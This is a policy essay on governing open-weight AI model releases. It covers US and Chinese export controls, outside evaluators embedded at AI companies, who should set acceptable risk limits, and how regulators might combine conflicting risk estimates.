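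A government could instead use export controls to require a licence before a developer publishes a model. But export controls depend on knowing who receives the technology, and an article in Just Security points out that a developer that checked every recipient would no longer be offering open access. Export controls would also do little about misuse by people inside the country.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one. The November rule restricts how foreign data centres with American chips can serve companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It could slow the training of future open models in those countries, but it applies whether a model helps with weapons or only writes good software, so it can't replace a risk threshold.

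China's draft export controls would also leave open release mostly unrestricted. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The ministry would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to search for software flaws. Its spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, with approval almost as soon as a company applies (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The controls would not cover technology that is already public or access through an API or an app.

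The public could comment until November 15. In the meantime, exporters have to register the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, but they don't have to estimate misuse risk. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release by October 22, according to an account affiliated with state television.

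The draft is lenient, but Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He says it evidently didn't consider models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, but he thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could change its mind.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff members of METR, an evaluation nonprofit, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask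 for a delay.

These evaluators can check much more of a risk estimate than someone who reads only the public report. For example, they could find out how many times a company ran a test, or whether it reported only the most convenient result. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. However, bank examiners represent an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its objections and depends on Anthropic for continued access.

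Delaying the evaluator's report matters most for open weights, because the report can change the outcome only if it comes out before the weights do. Companies could promise not to publish weights until the evaluator has had a chance to object publicly. Redactions should never hide the evaluator's overall conclusion.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. Such checks would make a voluntary arrangement more like bank supervision if an authority could act on the audit.

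### Who should choose the acceptable risk

The strongest argument for a public limit is that the public would bear most of the harm. A company that publishes a model gains customers and influence, while the victims of an epidemic might never have used its products. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that makers of food and medicines can't be the sole judges of their own products' safety. They object that Google alone decided where to set its threshold for hacking, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed it, and what to do about it. They want government, academia and civil society to help set the limits, and they don't count industry groups as independent if leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

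A legislature can set a limit on risk without knowing how to estimate the risk itself. It can decide that a release may add at most a given number of expected deaths without understanding virology, just as it can limit the risk from nuclear power without knowing how to design a reactor. Governments may still know too little about AI to judge whether a model is below the limit. The June directive supports this concern if Anthropic's account is accurate, because officials seem to have treated a common ability as a special danger. A legislature therefore needs competent testers to make that judgment, and AISI and CAISI already do some of this work.

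Political misuse is a more serious worry, because an official who can block a model for safety reasons can also use that power to punish a company or reward its rival. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. An unpublished threshold makes favouritism hard to detect. Anthropic disputed the June directive, but said in the same statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts.

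American constitutional law may require some of these protections anyway. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system. American courts have generally allowed officials to license speech only with clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Those requirements would be useful for weights even if courts decide that weights are not speech, because a long unexplained delay can do as much damage as a refusal.

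The hardest objection concerns developers in other countries. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in America probably wouldn't slow China and would push users towards Chinese models. This argument is persuasive for a model that only equals what Chinese companies already publish, but weaker for one that would become the strongest open model in the world.

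The US government could try to restrict the foreign models instead. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions might deter American businesses from using a Chinese model, but they would give a criminal who had already downloaded it little reason to stop.

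A shared limit would work better, but governments haven't agreed on one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel conclude in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for the risks of open weights. Tse and colleagues found no thresholds written specifically for open models. They cite a United Nations scientific panel that calls shared thresholds urgent, and propose that open models trigger closer scrutiny at a lower level of ability than closed ones.

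For now, it is probably best for a legislature to set the acceptable risk and for independent testers to estimate whether a model exceeds it. A regulator could then block a release, subject to quick review by a court.

### Checks that work when experts disagree

Some outside checks don't depend on agreement about the risk. An auditor can establish that a company skipped a promised test even if virologists disagree about what the test would have found.

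| Check | What it examines | What it can compel | Open weights | If experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Procedure, estimate and decision | Documents, testing, restriction or recall; fines | Covered if they pose systemic risk; copies remain | Officials can ask whether the margin covers the disagreement |
| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | Procedure and public statements | Publication and compliance with the company's own framework; fines | Covered above a compute threshold | Works |
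| US voluntary testing | Hacking ability | Nothing, formally | American models reportedly exempt | Adds an estimate that the public can't see |
| US export controls | Decision | Withdrawal of hosted access | Little effect after publication | Officials can act anyway, with a risk of arbitrary decisions |
| China's draft controls | Recipient, technology and use | Registration; licences or bans | Automatic licences; public technology excluded | Registration still works |
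| Embedded evaluators | Procedure and estimate, within the agreed access | Nothing | Useful only if they report before release | They can publish a rival estimate |

Suppose the legal limit on added risk is 0.1 percentage points. The developer estimates that its open model would add 0.04 points, and an embedded evaluator estimates 0.15. Under a law like California's, the attorney general could check that the developer had followed its published method and hadn't misled the public about the dispute, but couldn't block the release. The European Commission could ask why a margin of 0.06 points below the limit was enough when a qualified evaluator's estimate was 0.11 points higher than the developer's.

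A regulator that had to decide would need a rule for combining the estimates. Using the average, 0.095, would allow the release, while requiring both estimates to be below the limit would block it. The second rule is more cautious, but it gives the most pessimistic assessor a veto, and with ten assessors, at least one estimate may always be above the limit. Either rule could be reasonable, but the regulator should choose the rule and the assessors before anyone tests the model.
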